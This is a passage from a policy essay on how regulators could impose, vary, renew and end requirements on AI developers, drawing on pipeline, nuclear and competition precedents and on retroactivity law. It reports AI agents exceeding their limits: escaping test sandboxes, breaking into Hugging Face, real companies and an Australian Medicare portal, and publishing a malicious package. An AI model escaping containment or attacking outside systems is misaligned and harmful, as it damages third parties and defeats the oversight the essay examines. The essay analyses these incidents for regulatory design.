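Employees can report what their managers have decided to ignore. Somebody at OpenAI saw the message board in May and could have warned a regulator weeks before the attack. But an employee may see only part of the system or have a grievance against the company. One employee's account is therefore seldom enough to justify stopping a model, though it usually justifies a demand for documents.

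Official testing gives the regulator evidence that the company has not selected, but the result depends heavily on how officials set up the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An official test full of impossible tasks might make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. If OpenAI's hundredfold figure is right, a model that attacks infrastructure in 10% of runs under one set-up might do so in 0.1% under another, and that difference would decide whether either of the invented orders was justified. Officials would also need a better sandbox than OpenAI's, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a safety test.

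### Weaker evidence, milder requirements

Because a cheaper order needs a lower probability, a statute could match the strength of the evidence to the severity of the requirement. A simple scale might look like this:

| Evidence | Requirement it could support |
|---|---|
| One unconfirmed alert or employee's report | Preserve records, answer questions, warn the regulator before restarting a test |
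| A documented escape | Suspend similar tests until an outsider has checked the containment |
| Independent sources that agree serious harm is likely | Take the model offline for a limited period |

On this scale, the June alert would have required OpenAI to explain itself, although an official might have agreed with the on-call staff that the run could continue. The July break-in would have allowed the regulator to suspend the tests, and they would not have resumed on 7 July. An outside checker might still have approved the sandbox, because the agents later escaped through a flaw nobody had known about. The suspension would have prevented the attack only while it lasted, unless the checker had insisted on removing the shared server.

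A mild order isn't always worth making, because it may also avert less harm. If the possible loss is $1 billion, an order that costs $2 million but averts only 1% of the loss is justified only if the probability of the loss is above 20%, whereas the $90 million order that averts half is justified above 18%. Orders to keep records or answer questions usually avert little harm directly. They help by improving the regulator's estimate of *p*, so they make sense only if the regulator has the staff to read the answers and the power to act on them.

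A scale can also be too slow if the regulator has to try each level in turn. OpenAI's agents went from running code on part of one Hugging Face server to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A regulator working through the levels would still have been asking for documents when the attack ended. The law should let officials go straight to the level that the evidence supports.

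The opposite risk is that small requirements accumulate. A regulator with weak evidence could impose ten orders costing $9 million each, burdening a company as much as a single $90 million order would, without meeting the higher standard of proof. To prevent this, the statute could make the regulator justify each new requirement against the combined cost of those already in force.

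## How requirements are varied, renewed and ended

An order whose benefits outweigh its burdens when a regulator makes it may not be worth keeping six months later. The order requiring the company to keep its model offline until someone has tested the sandbox may become too strict if the company builds a much stronger sandbox, or too weak if it puts a more capable model in the old one. The order may also restrict the wrong thing. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal server that supplied them with software, so an order that dealt only with direct internet connections would not have covered their route. A regulator that can impose requirements but not change them has to choose between enforcing an order that is no longer suitable and dropping it.

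### How quickly a requirement goes out of date

One way to measure the pace of AI is the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every four months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/4).

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in 90 days and 8 in a year. A regulator that designed a containment test for models capable of two-hour tasks would, a year later, be applying it to models capable of sixteen-hour tasks. If the length doubled every eight months instead, the factors would be 1.3 and 2.8.

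These factors measure how outdated the assumptions behind a requirement are, not how dangerous a model is. Danger depends on the tasks, the systems the model can reach, and whether it or its users would do harm. A model that can work eight times as long on a spreadsheet is not eight times as likely to break into a hospital's network. The doubling time supplies none of the four quantities in the earlier rule for when an order is worth its cost, *p* × *L* × *r* > *C*. It is only a guide to how soon someone should estimate them again.

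Requirements also become outdated for different reasons. An order about a company's sandbox becomes outdated as the company puts newer models inside, while an order about one finished model becomes outdated as conditions outside the model change. Other companies may release models that can do the same work, or defenders may repair the flaws that the model could exploit, and either would be a reason to loosen the order. Users may also discover abilities that nobody had tested for, which would be a reason to tighten it.

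### Who has to make the case for ending it

| Way of ending a requirement | Who carries the burden | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The regulator, which must justify renewal | The requirement ends |
| Conditions for release | The company, which must meet them | It continues |
| Periodic review | The regulator, which must look again but need not prove anything | It continues |
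| Application by the company | The company, which must justify the change | It continues |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, because the side that bears it loses if neither side can prove much. Inconclusive evidence favours the company when an order has a fixed expiry, such as the FRONTIER Act's 90 days, and favours keeping the order under the other three arrangements.

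An expiry date can also end something useful by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, had a ten-year limit. It lapsed briefly in October 2025 because of a government shutdown, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), though the practical effect seems to have been small. Congress has since extended it for short periods. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest extension ran to 11 December 2026 and that banks and utilities wanted the protection to last until 2035. A regulator can renew an order more easily than Congress can renew a statute, but staff shortages or a change of minister could still cause a useful order to lapse.

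Stating the conditions for lifting a requirement gives the company something to work towards. Commerce's first letter to Anthropic set no such conditions and was to last "until further notice". But the regulator has to decide what would be good enough at the start, when it knows least. A condition can also become outdated, since a sandbox that passes last year's test may not contain this year's model.

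Periodic review never puts a useful order at risk, but officials who review their own decision may just confirm it. An application from the company uses what the company knows about its own improvements, but it works only if the regulator answers. Unanswered applications turned out to be a serious problem in American pipeline regulation.

### The pipeline directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the security of US pipelines. Within three months of a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, TSA issued two security directives to the operators of pipelines and gas facilities that it considered critical. The first required them to report cyber incidents, appoint a coordinator available at any hour, and look for gaps in their security. The second, issued in July, added specific protective measures.

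TSA used an emergency power that lets it skip advance notice and public comment. A directive made this way lapses after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it, as DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) explains. The board consists of cabinet members and the Director of National Intelligence, or their delegates, and a National Security Council representative. Ratification would give the first directive indefinite effect, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* (2021) noted, but TSA chose to set the one-year expiry dates.

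Operators complained that the second directive was too prescriptive and ignored differences between their systems. They could ask TSA to approve alternative measures, and made more than 380 requests, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). In July 2021 TSA's head, David Pekoske, told a Senate hearing that the agency reviewed these requests "relatively quickly" (Cybersecurity Dive). A year later it had processed 41 of the 380, according to Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives* (2022). At that rate the rest would have taken about eight more years, though TSA had by then assigned extra staff.

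The directive's deadlines kept approaching while operators waited for TSA to answer their requests for variations. In a joint letter published by GPA Midstream (2021), trade associations asked TSA not to penalise companies that were still waiting. The associations had an interest in weaker rules, but the request was reasonable, because a company that has applied for a variation in good time needs to know whether the old terms bind it in the meantime.

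TSA dealt with the problem in July 2022 by rewriting the second directive to specify results, and called the new measures "performance-based – rather than prescriptive" (TSA, 2022). Operators must, for example, stop an intrusion into their office computers from disrupting the systems that run the pipeline, but each proposes its own way of doing so. TSA approves each company's plan and then inspects the company to check that it follows the plan. The directives bind a class of companies, but each approved plan works much like a requirement set for one company.

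The rewriting also made the directive go out of date more slowly, because an instruction to keep two networks apart is more likely to still apply after the technology changes than an instruction to install a particular product. A regulator could similarly order an AI developer to let nothing out of a sandbox and let the company decide how, though the regulator would still need a way to check the result.

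TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), a later version of the second directive, also requires a company to ask TSA to amend its plan if the company makes or intends a change that will last 45 days or more. TSA may approve the amendment if it serves the public and transport security and still provides the level of security the directive requires. If TSA refuses, the company has 30 days to petition for reconsideration.

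The company can file its request up to 50 days after the change takes effect, so TSA may not learn of the change for weeks. That delay may be tolerable for a pipeline operator's passwords, but it would be much too long for an AI developer that gave a possibly insecure sandbox access to a few websites, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in three days.

### Making the regulator justify new demands

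TSA can tighten a directive without consulting anyone first. By contrast, according to its 1990 guidelines, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects to impose "backfits", but only after a formal and systematic review. A backfit is a change to a plant, or to how its owner runs it, that results from a new rule or a new staff interpretation after the owner has received a permit or licence.

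The review became formal because informal demands had caused problems. In the 1980s GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the NRC needed a clearer definition of backfitting. It also concluded that utilities should not have to comply with new demands unless a designated official had imposed them based on a documented analysis.

Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the NRC normally has to establish, before it imposes a backfit, that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase would justify the direct and indirect costs to the particular plant. In its analysis, the NRC considers, where relevant, the cost of shutting the plant down during the work, the risk that extra complexity creates new dangers, and whether the demand is interim or final. If it is interim, the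 NRC also has to consider why.

The NRC can skip this test in three cases:

- the plant needs the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or its own written commitments;
- the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public;
- the NRC is defining or redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

The regulator must document its reasons, but in an emergency it can act first and document them afterwards. If there are several ways to reach adequate protection, the plant's owner can ordinarily choose among them.

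The exception for adequate protection came from a lawsuit. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the previous rule broke the Atomic Energy Act by allowing the NRC to consider economic costs, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC adopted a revised rule in 1988, under which it weighs costs only when it wants more than adequate protection (NRC, 1998). Up to that level, a plant must comply whatever the cost, though cost can influence how it does so.

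How much the rule restrains the NRC depends on where the NRC draws this line. A table of NRC orders shows that in 2012 it ordered some plants to install more reliable containment vents, which it classed as necessary for adequate protection. In 2013 it ordered vents that would also work in a severe accident, which it justified by their costs and benefits. In the same period it required new instruments for spent-fuel pools under an "administrative exemption". Each choice may have had good technical reasons, but a regulator that can redefine "adequate" has considerable freedom to avoid the harder test.

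An AI developer has a weaker claim to this kind of protection than a reactor owner, who spends years building to an approved design and cannot cheaply alter it. The developer replaces its models every few months anyway. Nor is there a settled level of adequate protection for AI, so a regulator would either invoke the exception constantly or produce cost-benefit analyses full of guesses. The rule's requirement for written reasons and the company's freedom to choose how to comply would transfer better. That freedom would suit AI because a regulator may be able to judge a sandbox without having the expertise to design one.

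### A standing duty to review

Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can place requirements on a single digital company once it has designated the company as having "strategic market status". A requirement must be proportionate, and might oblige the company to deal with users on reasonable terms or let them choose freely between services, according to Clifford Chance's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024).

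Section 25 of the Act, in force since January 2025, requires the CMA to keep under review whether to impose, vary or revoke a conduct requirement, how far the company is complying with it, how effective it is, and whether to enforce it. Under section 22, the CMA can revoke a requirement from any date it chooses by giving the company notice. Section 35 similarly requires it to review the orders it makes when enforcing requirements.

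This duty makes the regulator ask whether a requirement works, which neither an expiry date nor a nuclear-style test for new demands does. Without it, an ineffective order could stay in force for years because the company has adapted to it and officials have turned to other work. The duty applies equally to tightening and loosening requirements.

Section 25's weakness is that it sets no timetable, so a company would find it hard to prove that the CMA had failed to keep something "under review". The CMA must review the designation itself at least once every five years, which is far too long an interval for AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every four months for five years, it would grow about 33,000 times. That is not a forecast, but even a much slower trend would leave a five-year-old AI requirement badly out of date.

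### Whether tightening and loosening need the same showing

The calculation for a variation resembles the one for a new order, except that only the difference counts. Let Δ*r* be the change in the share of the loss that the order averts, and Δ*C* the change in its cost. Tightening is worth making when

*p* × *L* × Δ*r* > Δ*C*.

Suppose adding email to the containment order would cost the company another $10 million and raise the share of a $1 billion loss that the order averts from 50% to 60%. The addition is justified if the chance of harm is above 10%. If the regulator adds email and later estimates the chance at 8%, it should remove it again. On the arithmetic alone, the regulator needs as strong a case to loosen a requirement as to tighten it.

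There are two reasons to depart from this symmetry. First, a mistake in loosening is more likely to cause irreversible harm. Letting the company publish a model's weights is the extreme case, because nobody can recall every copy. Second, the company holds most of the evidence about its own improvements, so it is fair to make it show that its new sandbox works, as TSA does with amended plans. But a regulator that imposed the order on a modest suspicion should not demand certainty before relaxing it, because orders would then only become stricter.

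Notice should also differ between tightening and loosening an order, because different people bear the consequences. Before tightening an order, the regulator should give the company its reasons and a chance to respond, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The company needs less protection when the regulator loosens an order at its request, but the people the order protected may never hear of the change. Publishing the decision and the general reasons for it would at least let outsiders object.

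Making a variation temporary can reduce the risk of loosening a requirement. For example, the regulator could let a company connect its model to three websites for 30 days, then check the records and decide whether to extend the permission. The stricter terms would return unless the regulator extended it, so the expiry date would protect the public rather than the company.

### Renewal by habit

Critics of temporary powers say that officials renew them without much thought. The pipeline directives support this up to a point. Scott Gorton, who runs TSA's policy for surface transport, told Industrial Cyber's *TSA directives enhance oil and gas pipeline cybersecurity* that directives are "intended to be temporary measures". Yet TSA renewed both of them every year:

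| Renewal | Issued | Old version expired | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First directive | 27 May 2022 | 28 May 2022 | Incident reports due in 24 hours, up from 12 |
| Second directive | 21 July 2022 | 26 July 2022 | Rewritten around results |
| First directive | 22 May 2023 | 29 May 2023 | Extended for a year |
| Second directive | 26 July 2023 | 27 July 2023 | Yearly exercises and a schedule for checking security measures |
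| First directive | 29 May 2024 | 29 May 2024 | Minor clarifications |
| Second directive | 26 July 2024 | 27 July 2024 | Clearer definitions and deadlines |

All six renewals came in the last week, so companies had very little time to prepare for any change. The oversight board ratified all six, along with the two original directives and two revisions from December 2021. In 2024 it authorised TSA to extend the expiry dates without further ratification, provided that TSA changed nothing else, determined that conditions warranted the extension, recorded that determination and notified the board. TSA lists new versions of both directives in May 2025, and a paperwork filing from January 2026 still covered the second series (TSA, 2026).

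The record also contains evidence against the objection. The 2022 rewrite was a real change, and even small revisions helped. The 2023 version required companies to check at least 30% of their security measures each year and all of them within three years, but three years at 30% covers only 90%. TSA changed the figure to one-third in 2024, after operators asked for clarification. The expiry dates forced TSA to make a fresh decision every year, though they don't explain every revision, since TSA revised both directives in December 2021, before they expired.

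A long run of renewals doesn't prove that a regulator is acting out of habit, because the danger may persist. If a danger has a 90% chance of lasting through each 90-day term, it will last through four terms about 66% of the time, and a diligent regulator would then have renewed the order each time. The reasons given for renewal are better evidence of habit than the number of renewals. TSA cited the continuing threat to pipelines, which could justify a directive indefinitely. An order about one company's sandbox ought to depend on facts about that sandbox, such as the results of a recent test, and a regulator that renews the order without such facts is probably doing so out of habit.

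TSA's 2024 directive repeated a plan to make the requirements more permanent through rulemaking, with public comment. Rulemaking suits a need that lasts for years and affects a whole class of companies.

### Waiting out an order

A short expiry could have the opposite problem of letting a company do nothing until the order lapses, but the evidence for this is thin. Rick Kaun of Verve Industrial, an industrial security company, told Industrial Cyber in 2023 that he expected some pipeline operators to treat the directives as a nuisance or "time-based obstacle" and do the minimum. This was a prediction, and his company stood to gain if operators took security more seriously. Operators who expected yearly renewal also had little reason to wait for the directives to lapse.

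Whether waiting pays depends on the chance of renewal. Suppose that a company loses $500,000 for every day its model is offline, and that repairing the sandbox would cost $60 million and take 30 days. If the company starts at once, it spends $60 million and loses $15 million in sales, a total of $75 million. If it waits out a 90-day order, it loses $45 million and may never have to make the repair. But if the regulator renews the order, with probability *q*, the company then has to pay for the repair as well. Waiting is cheaper only when

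45 + 75*q* < 75,

or when the chance of renewal is below 40%.

A regulator can therefore discourage waiting by making clear that it will renew the order for as long as the sandbox leaks. A condition for early release also helps, because the company in the example could be back online after 30 days instead of 90. The regulator would need enough staff to check the repair promptly. If the check took another 60 days, repairing the sandbox immediately would cost $105 million, and waiting would be cheaper whenever the chance of renewal was below about 57%.

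The company might also abandon the restricted model and release a newer one. At the assumed pace, the successor could handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the old model could by the time a 90-day order expired, and the old model might no longer be worth selling. Renewing the order against the old model would then achieve little. The regulator would have to extend the order to the successor, which would tighten it, and would need evidence that the successor poses the same danger.

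## Whether a requirement can reach past conduct

The orders discussed so far mostly govern what a company does next. Often, though, a regulator will learn of a danger, or get the power to deal with it, only after the company has released the model and the model has done some damage. A company that receives an order at that point will probably call it retroactive, a word that covers three quite different things:

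- punishing the company for an act that was lawful at the time;
- attaching new duties to a model that the company has already trained or released;
- ordering the company to review or repair the effects of what it did earlier, which is a remedial requirement.

The encyclopedia entry *Retroactivity of Legislation (Update)* defines retroactive legislation as legislation that applies new legal consequences to conduct that occurred before it took effect. Punishing a company for a release that was lawful at the time fits that definition. Stopping further sales of the same model does not appear to, because those sales have not happened yet. A remedial requirement is harder to classify, since the company has to act now but only because of something it did before.

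### Why the law is strictest about punishment

If a legislature fines a company for a release that was lawful at the time, the company had no chance to avoid the fine, and the fine cannot deter a release that has already happened. Retroactive punishment also makes favouritism easier, because legislators can identify the companies a law will punish before they pass it, which they can't do with certainty when the law covers only future conduct. Identifying them is especially easy in an industry with so few frontier developers.

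Most of these objections do not apply to an order to search last month's records. The company can obey the order from the day it arrives, and obeying may still prevent harm, because a stolen password stays useful to a thief until its owner changes it. The company can fairly complain that it would have been more careful if it had known it would later have to pay for a clean-up. Legislatures have sometimes overridden that complaint too. Under the US Superfund law of 1980, companies have had to pay to clean up toxic waste they dumped lawfully before the law existed.

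New duties for an existing model fall in between. The owner of an old building may have to install fire alarms that nobody required when it was built, and few people would call that a punishment. But the owner spent money under the old rules, so the more the new duty costs to meet, the stronger the case for extra time.

### What the legal authorities allow

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU member state, forbids convicting people of acts that were not crimes when they committed them, or giving them a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. Governments cannot suspend Article 7 even in wartime. They also cannot avoid it by calling a penalty something else, because the European Court of Human Rights decides for itself whether a measure is a penalty. In *Welch v. United Kingdom* (1995), the court ruled that confiscating a drug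 dealer's assets under provisions that took effect after his offences was a penalty, despite the British government's argument that it was not. A regulator that demanded a very large "remedial" payment for a model release that was lawful at the time might lose in the same way.

The US Constitution also bans retroactive criminal punishment, but it gives Congress more freedom to make civil laws retroactive. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*. Barbara Landgraf had suffered sexual harassment at work, which was already illegal, but the law at the time did not let her recover damages for it. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed such damages. The Court refused to apply the new provision to her case because Congress had not clearly extended it to past conduct.

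The U.S. Supreme Court treats a statute as retroactive if it impairs rights people had when they acted, increases their liability for past conduct, or imposes new duties on completed transactions. Courts presume that Congress intended none of these effects unless it clearly indicated otherwise. The Court added that a statute is not retroactive merely because it upsets people's expectations. Courts may also apply a new law on injunctions to a dispute that began earlier, because injunctions govern future conduct.

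Agencies have less freedom than Congress to make rules retroactive. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency can do so only if Congress has expressly given it that power. The case concerned a limit on what Medicare, the American programme that insures older people, paid hospitals for their costs. After a court struck down the original rule, the government reissued it in 1984 and applied it to earlier years to reclaim money. Congress now allows retroactive changes to Medicare rules only when they are necessary to comply with a statute or when failing to apply them retroactively would be contrary to the public interest, as the law firm Akin Gump explains.

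Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result in *Bowen*, thought that retroactive rulemaking was rare and so "evidently not a device indispensable to efficient government". According to *Retroactivity and Administrative Rulemaking*, he seems to have inferred its rarity largely from the number of citations in the government's brief, which is weak evidence.

*Bowen* does not stop an agency from examining the past. The government later made a rule letting it re-audit hospitals' old teaching costs to calculate later payments. In *Regions Hospital v. Shalala* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld the rule against a claim that it was invalidly retroactive, partly because the new audits applied the cost principles in force when the hospitals incurred those costs. An AI regulator could similarly defend a search of old test records, as long as it did not judge them by a standard created afterwards.

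EU law also starts from a presumption against retroactivity. In *Racke* (1979), the Court of Justice held that a measure normally cannot take effect before its publication, except where its purpose demands this and the authorities respect the legitimate expectations of the people affected. New rules ordinarily apply at once to the future effects of situations that arose before them. To establish a legitimate expectation, a company generally needs a precise assurance from an authority, and hoping that the law would stay the same is not enough.

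The AI Act has already created a problem of this kind. Mayer Brown (2025) dates model providers' duties from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine providers began a year later. A provider that neglected a duty in December 2025 and corrected the failure the following spring could argue that no fine applied at the time. That defence would not cover any breach that continued after 2 August 2026.

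Section 55N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* expressly lets British financial regulators impose requirements that refer to a company's past conduct, for example by making the company review that conduct or take remedial action. The conduct need not have broken a rule. To fine the company, the Financial Conduct Authority has to use a separate power that does depend on a breach.

American legislators have good reason to copy the express wording. Without it, a company could argue that an order to repair past damage imposes a new duty on a completed transaction, which courts applying *Landgraf* presume Congress did not intend. A power only to suspend or restrict a model, such as the one in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, would be a weak basis for such an order.

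### Extra time for older models in the EU

Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a provider that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended text, keeps that date. The Act generally exempts older high-risk AI systems unless their designs change significantly after the rules for them begin to apply, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

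The extra time can also cover modified models. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that the original and modified versions both get it if both reached the market before the cut-off, and that neither does if both came later. A company that heavily modifies a 2024 model today may become the provider of a new model, which probably gets no extra time. But Mayer Brown notes that the company would have to meet only the duties relevant to its modifications.

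The Commission's July 2025 guidelines go a little further for older models. The Commission does not expect a provider to retrain a model, or make it unlearn material, where this is not possible for past actions, but the provider has to disclose and justify the gap. These concessions probably do the public little harm, since newer models such as Claude Fable 5 get no extra time.

It is less clear whether the Commission could make a provider withdraw a dangerous older model before August 2027. The provider would argue that it does not yet have any duties for the Commission to enforce. The Commission could reply that Article 111(3) postpones the provider's duties but not the Commission's power to deal with a systemic risk.

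### Five orders about one model

Suppose a company legally releases a model in March. In May, while working for a customer, the model breaks into the servers of 20 outside organisations and copies some passwords. A regulator gains the power to impose requirements in June, and in July it considers five orders.

A fine for the release is the easiest to rule out. In Europe, Article 7 would prevent it if a court regarded the fine as a penalty, which is likely for a large fine meant to punish. In the United States, Congress would need to have said clearly that the new law covered conduct in March for a civil fine to apply. The company could still face punishment for the break-in in May if an older law already prohibited it. It could also face a fine for disobeying an order in July, because the disobedience would come after the power began.

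Withdrawal is lawful in principle because it affects only the use of the model from July onwards. The company's argument that it had built a business on a lawful release is unlikely, by itself, to establish a legitimate expectation in EU law or to make the order retroactive in American law. It would have a better argument if an official had promised in writing to leave the model alone for a year. The US government's help in testing Fable's safeguards before launch was much less than a promise. The more serious dispute would be over whether withdrawal was proportionate to the danger in July, and the May incident would be evidence of that danger.

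Searching the May logs does not change the legal status of anything the company did in May, so it raises few problems of retroactivity. But if the company routinely deletes its logs after 30 days and no law required it to keep them, the regulator will find nothing in July and cannot punish the company for that. To prevent this, the regulator should have ordered the company to preserve its records as soon as the power began.

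An American company might object to notifying the 20 organisations, arguing that the order adds a duty to an event that is already over. The regulator could answer that the danger is current, because somebody may still use the passwords and the servers may still have the same weaknesses. That is a good answer, but the regulator would not need it if the statute had words like those in section 55N. An order to compensate the organisations would be harder to justify, since *Landgraf* concerned compensatory as well as punitive damages.

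Whether the regulator can require retraining depends on how it words the order and how much the retraining would cost. If the order lets the company resume selling the model only after retraining it, it sets a condition for future sales, and the company can drop the model instead. An unconditional order to retrain a model that the company has already abandoned would prevent no harm and would look like punishment. A few days of extra training to stop the model attacking outside servers is a modest demand, but training a replacement from scratch could cost far more than any fine in the state statutes. A company ordered to do that could fairly argue that it was being punished.

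### Two companies that looked back

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI each began searching old records without a regulator's order. Their reviews, in the summer of 2026, found break-ins that the victims had not noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that supplied test environments. In six runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for the secret information that the exercise required them to find.

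In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

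The earliest break-in happened in April. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic chose which records to search and had an interest in calling the break-ins mainly an operational failure, though it was discussing an independent review with METR. A regulator with the power to order remedial reviews could have set the scope of the review and checked the result.

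The other case involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon.

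According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

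| | Anthropic's test incidents | OpenAI's Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From April | 19 June |
| Company identified it | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Company contacted those affected | 27 July | 10 September |
| Delay after identifying it | 3 days | At least 29 days |

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Kwon later told the parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even when the information was partial (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). By then the company was monitoring training in real time and had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

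A 72-hour reporting deadline running from 12 August would have brought the Medicare notice forward to 15 August. It would not have shortened the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI had the evidence in its records but had not recognised it. Only better monitoring or an earlier search could have done that. A regulator that learned of the Hugging Face attack in July could have used a remedial requirement to make other developers search at once. Anthropic's experience suggests that a narrow search can produce results in about a day.

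A narrow search can also miss incidents. Anthropic initially examined only cybersecurity tests. The same search of OpenAI's records would have missed the Medicare agent, which was doing ordinary research. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

OpenAI's wider review covers tests going back to November 2025 and about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by early October. To decide whether a search of that size is worth ordering, a regulator should count only the harm that it can still prevent. If the search finds *N* victims, and each avoids a further loss of *s* on average because it now knows, the search is worth its cost *C* when

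*N* × *s* > *C*.

If a 60-day search cost $30 million and found 100 victims, it would have to save them an average of at least $300,000 each to justify its cost. A victim whose server is still vulnerable might easily save that much, but one that fixed the weakness months ago would save almost nothing. A regulator could therefore start with the most recent records and those most likely to reveal a break-in, and extend the search if it found one.

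Prime Minister Anthony Albanese responded to the Medicare incident in November by announcing that Australia would require AI companies to report such breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that notifying anyone was currently at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation behind the announcement was only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

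Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review also suggested a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. Applying that offence to the June break-in would be retroactive punishment. A prosecution under Australia's existing law against computer intrusions would not be retroactive, but prosecutors might struggle to prove that anybody at OpenAI intended the break-in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled partly by AI, reports that police had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. If Parliament creates the planned regulator in 2027 and lets it examine past conduct, the regulator could still order OpenAI to search its records from June 2026.

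Companies might respond to such a power by keeping fewer records, since a company without logs has nothing for a regulator to search. A rule requiring every developer to keep its logs for a fixed period would remove that temptation. The law could also reduce penalties for companies that promptly report what they find, which HeadTopics expects Australia to do.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

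A company can withdraw a model such as Fable because customers reach it through computers that the company controls or rents. When the company stops answering requests, nobody outside it can use the model. If the company has instead published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model on their own computer, even after a recall notice.

Released model weights are harder to recall than cars. A manufacturer can usually trace a car's owner, but a developer often does not know who has the weights, because people pass them on and users may have fine-tuned them into new models under other names. Anyone who returns the file may also have kept copies. Ending the licence would give honest users a reason to stop using the model, but it would not help anyone find the remaining copies. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and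 a copy was on a public file-sharing network within about a week.

Even a very successful recall would probably leave some copies behind. If there are *n* copies and people delete each one with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is *d*ⁿ. With 500 copies and a 99% chance of deleting each, that is about 0.7%. Anyone with a surviving copy could make more at almost no cost. Removal had a similar limit, on a smaller scale, when Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The registry removed the package after about an hour, but that did not undo what it had already done on other people's computers.

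An order to withdraw released weights can still slow their spread, because the developer can stop distributing them, ask hosting sites to remove their copies, and warn known users. The regulator could also require the developer to describe the model's dangerous abilities to the people defending against them, so that they can fix the weaknesses it might exploit. These steps reduce the harm the copies can do, so the regulator should require them directly instead of demanding a recall that the developer cannot carry out.

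## How to keep the discretion from being open-ended

A regulator that can withdraw a model, order a search of old records or make a company warn its users can respond to the same danger in several ways, or do nothing. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, wrote that officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose, including whether to act at all. Many of his examples came from police officers and prosecutors, who decide every day not to pursue some people and rarely have to explain why.

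Davis accepted that government cannot work without discretion, since no rule fits every case. He wanted to remove unnecessary discretion and control the rest by confining, structuring and checking it. Confining discretion means setting limits on what an official may do. Structuring it means controlling how the official chooses within those limits, mainly by making policies, findings and reasons public. Checking it means having somebody else review the choice.

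He did not expect legislatures to set tight limits, so he urged agencies to narrow their own powers by making rules early. A new AI regulator would struggle to follow that advice, because it would have few cases to generalise from. The people who draft the statute would therefore have to do more to limit the regulator's discretion.

### Setting the limits

The simplest limit is a closed list of measures. A statute might let the regulator order a developer to:

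- suspend or restrict a model, or one use of it;
- keep a model or a test disconnected from outside systems;
- submit to an independent test;
- preserve and search its records;
- warn people whom the model has harmed or endangered.

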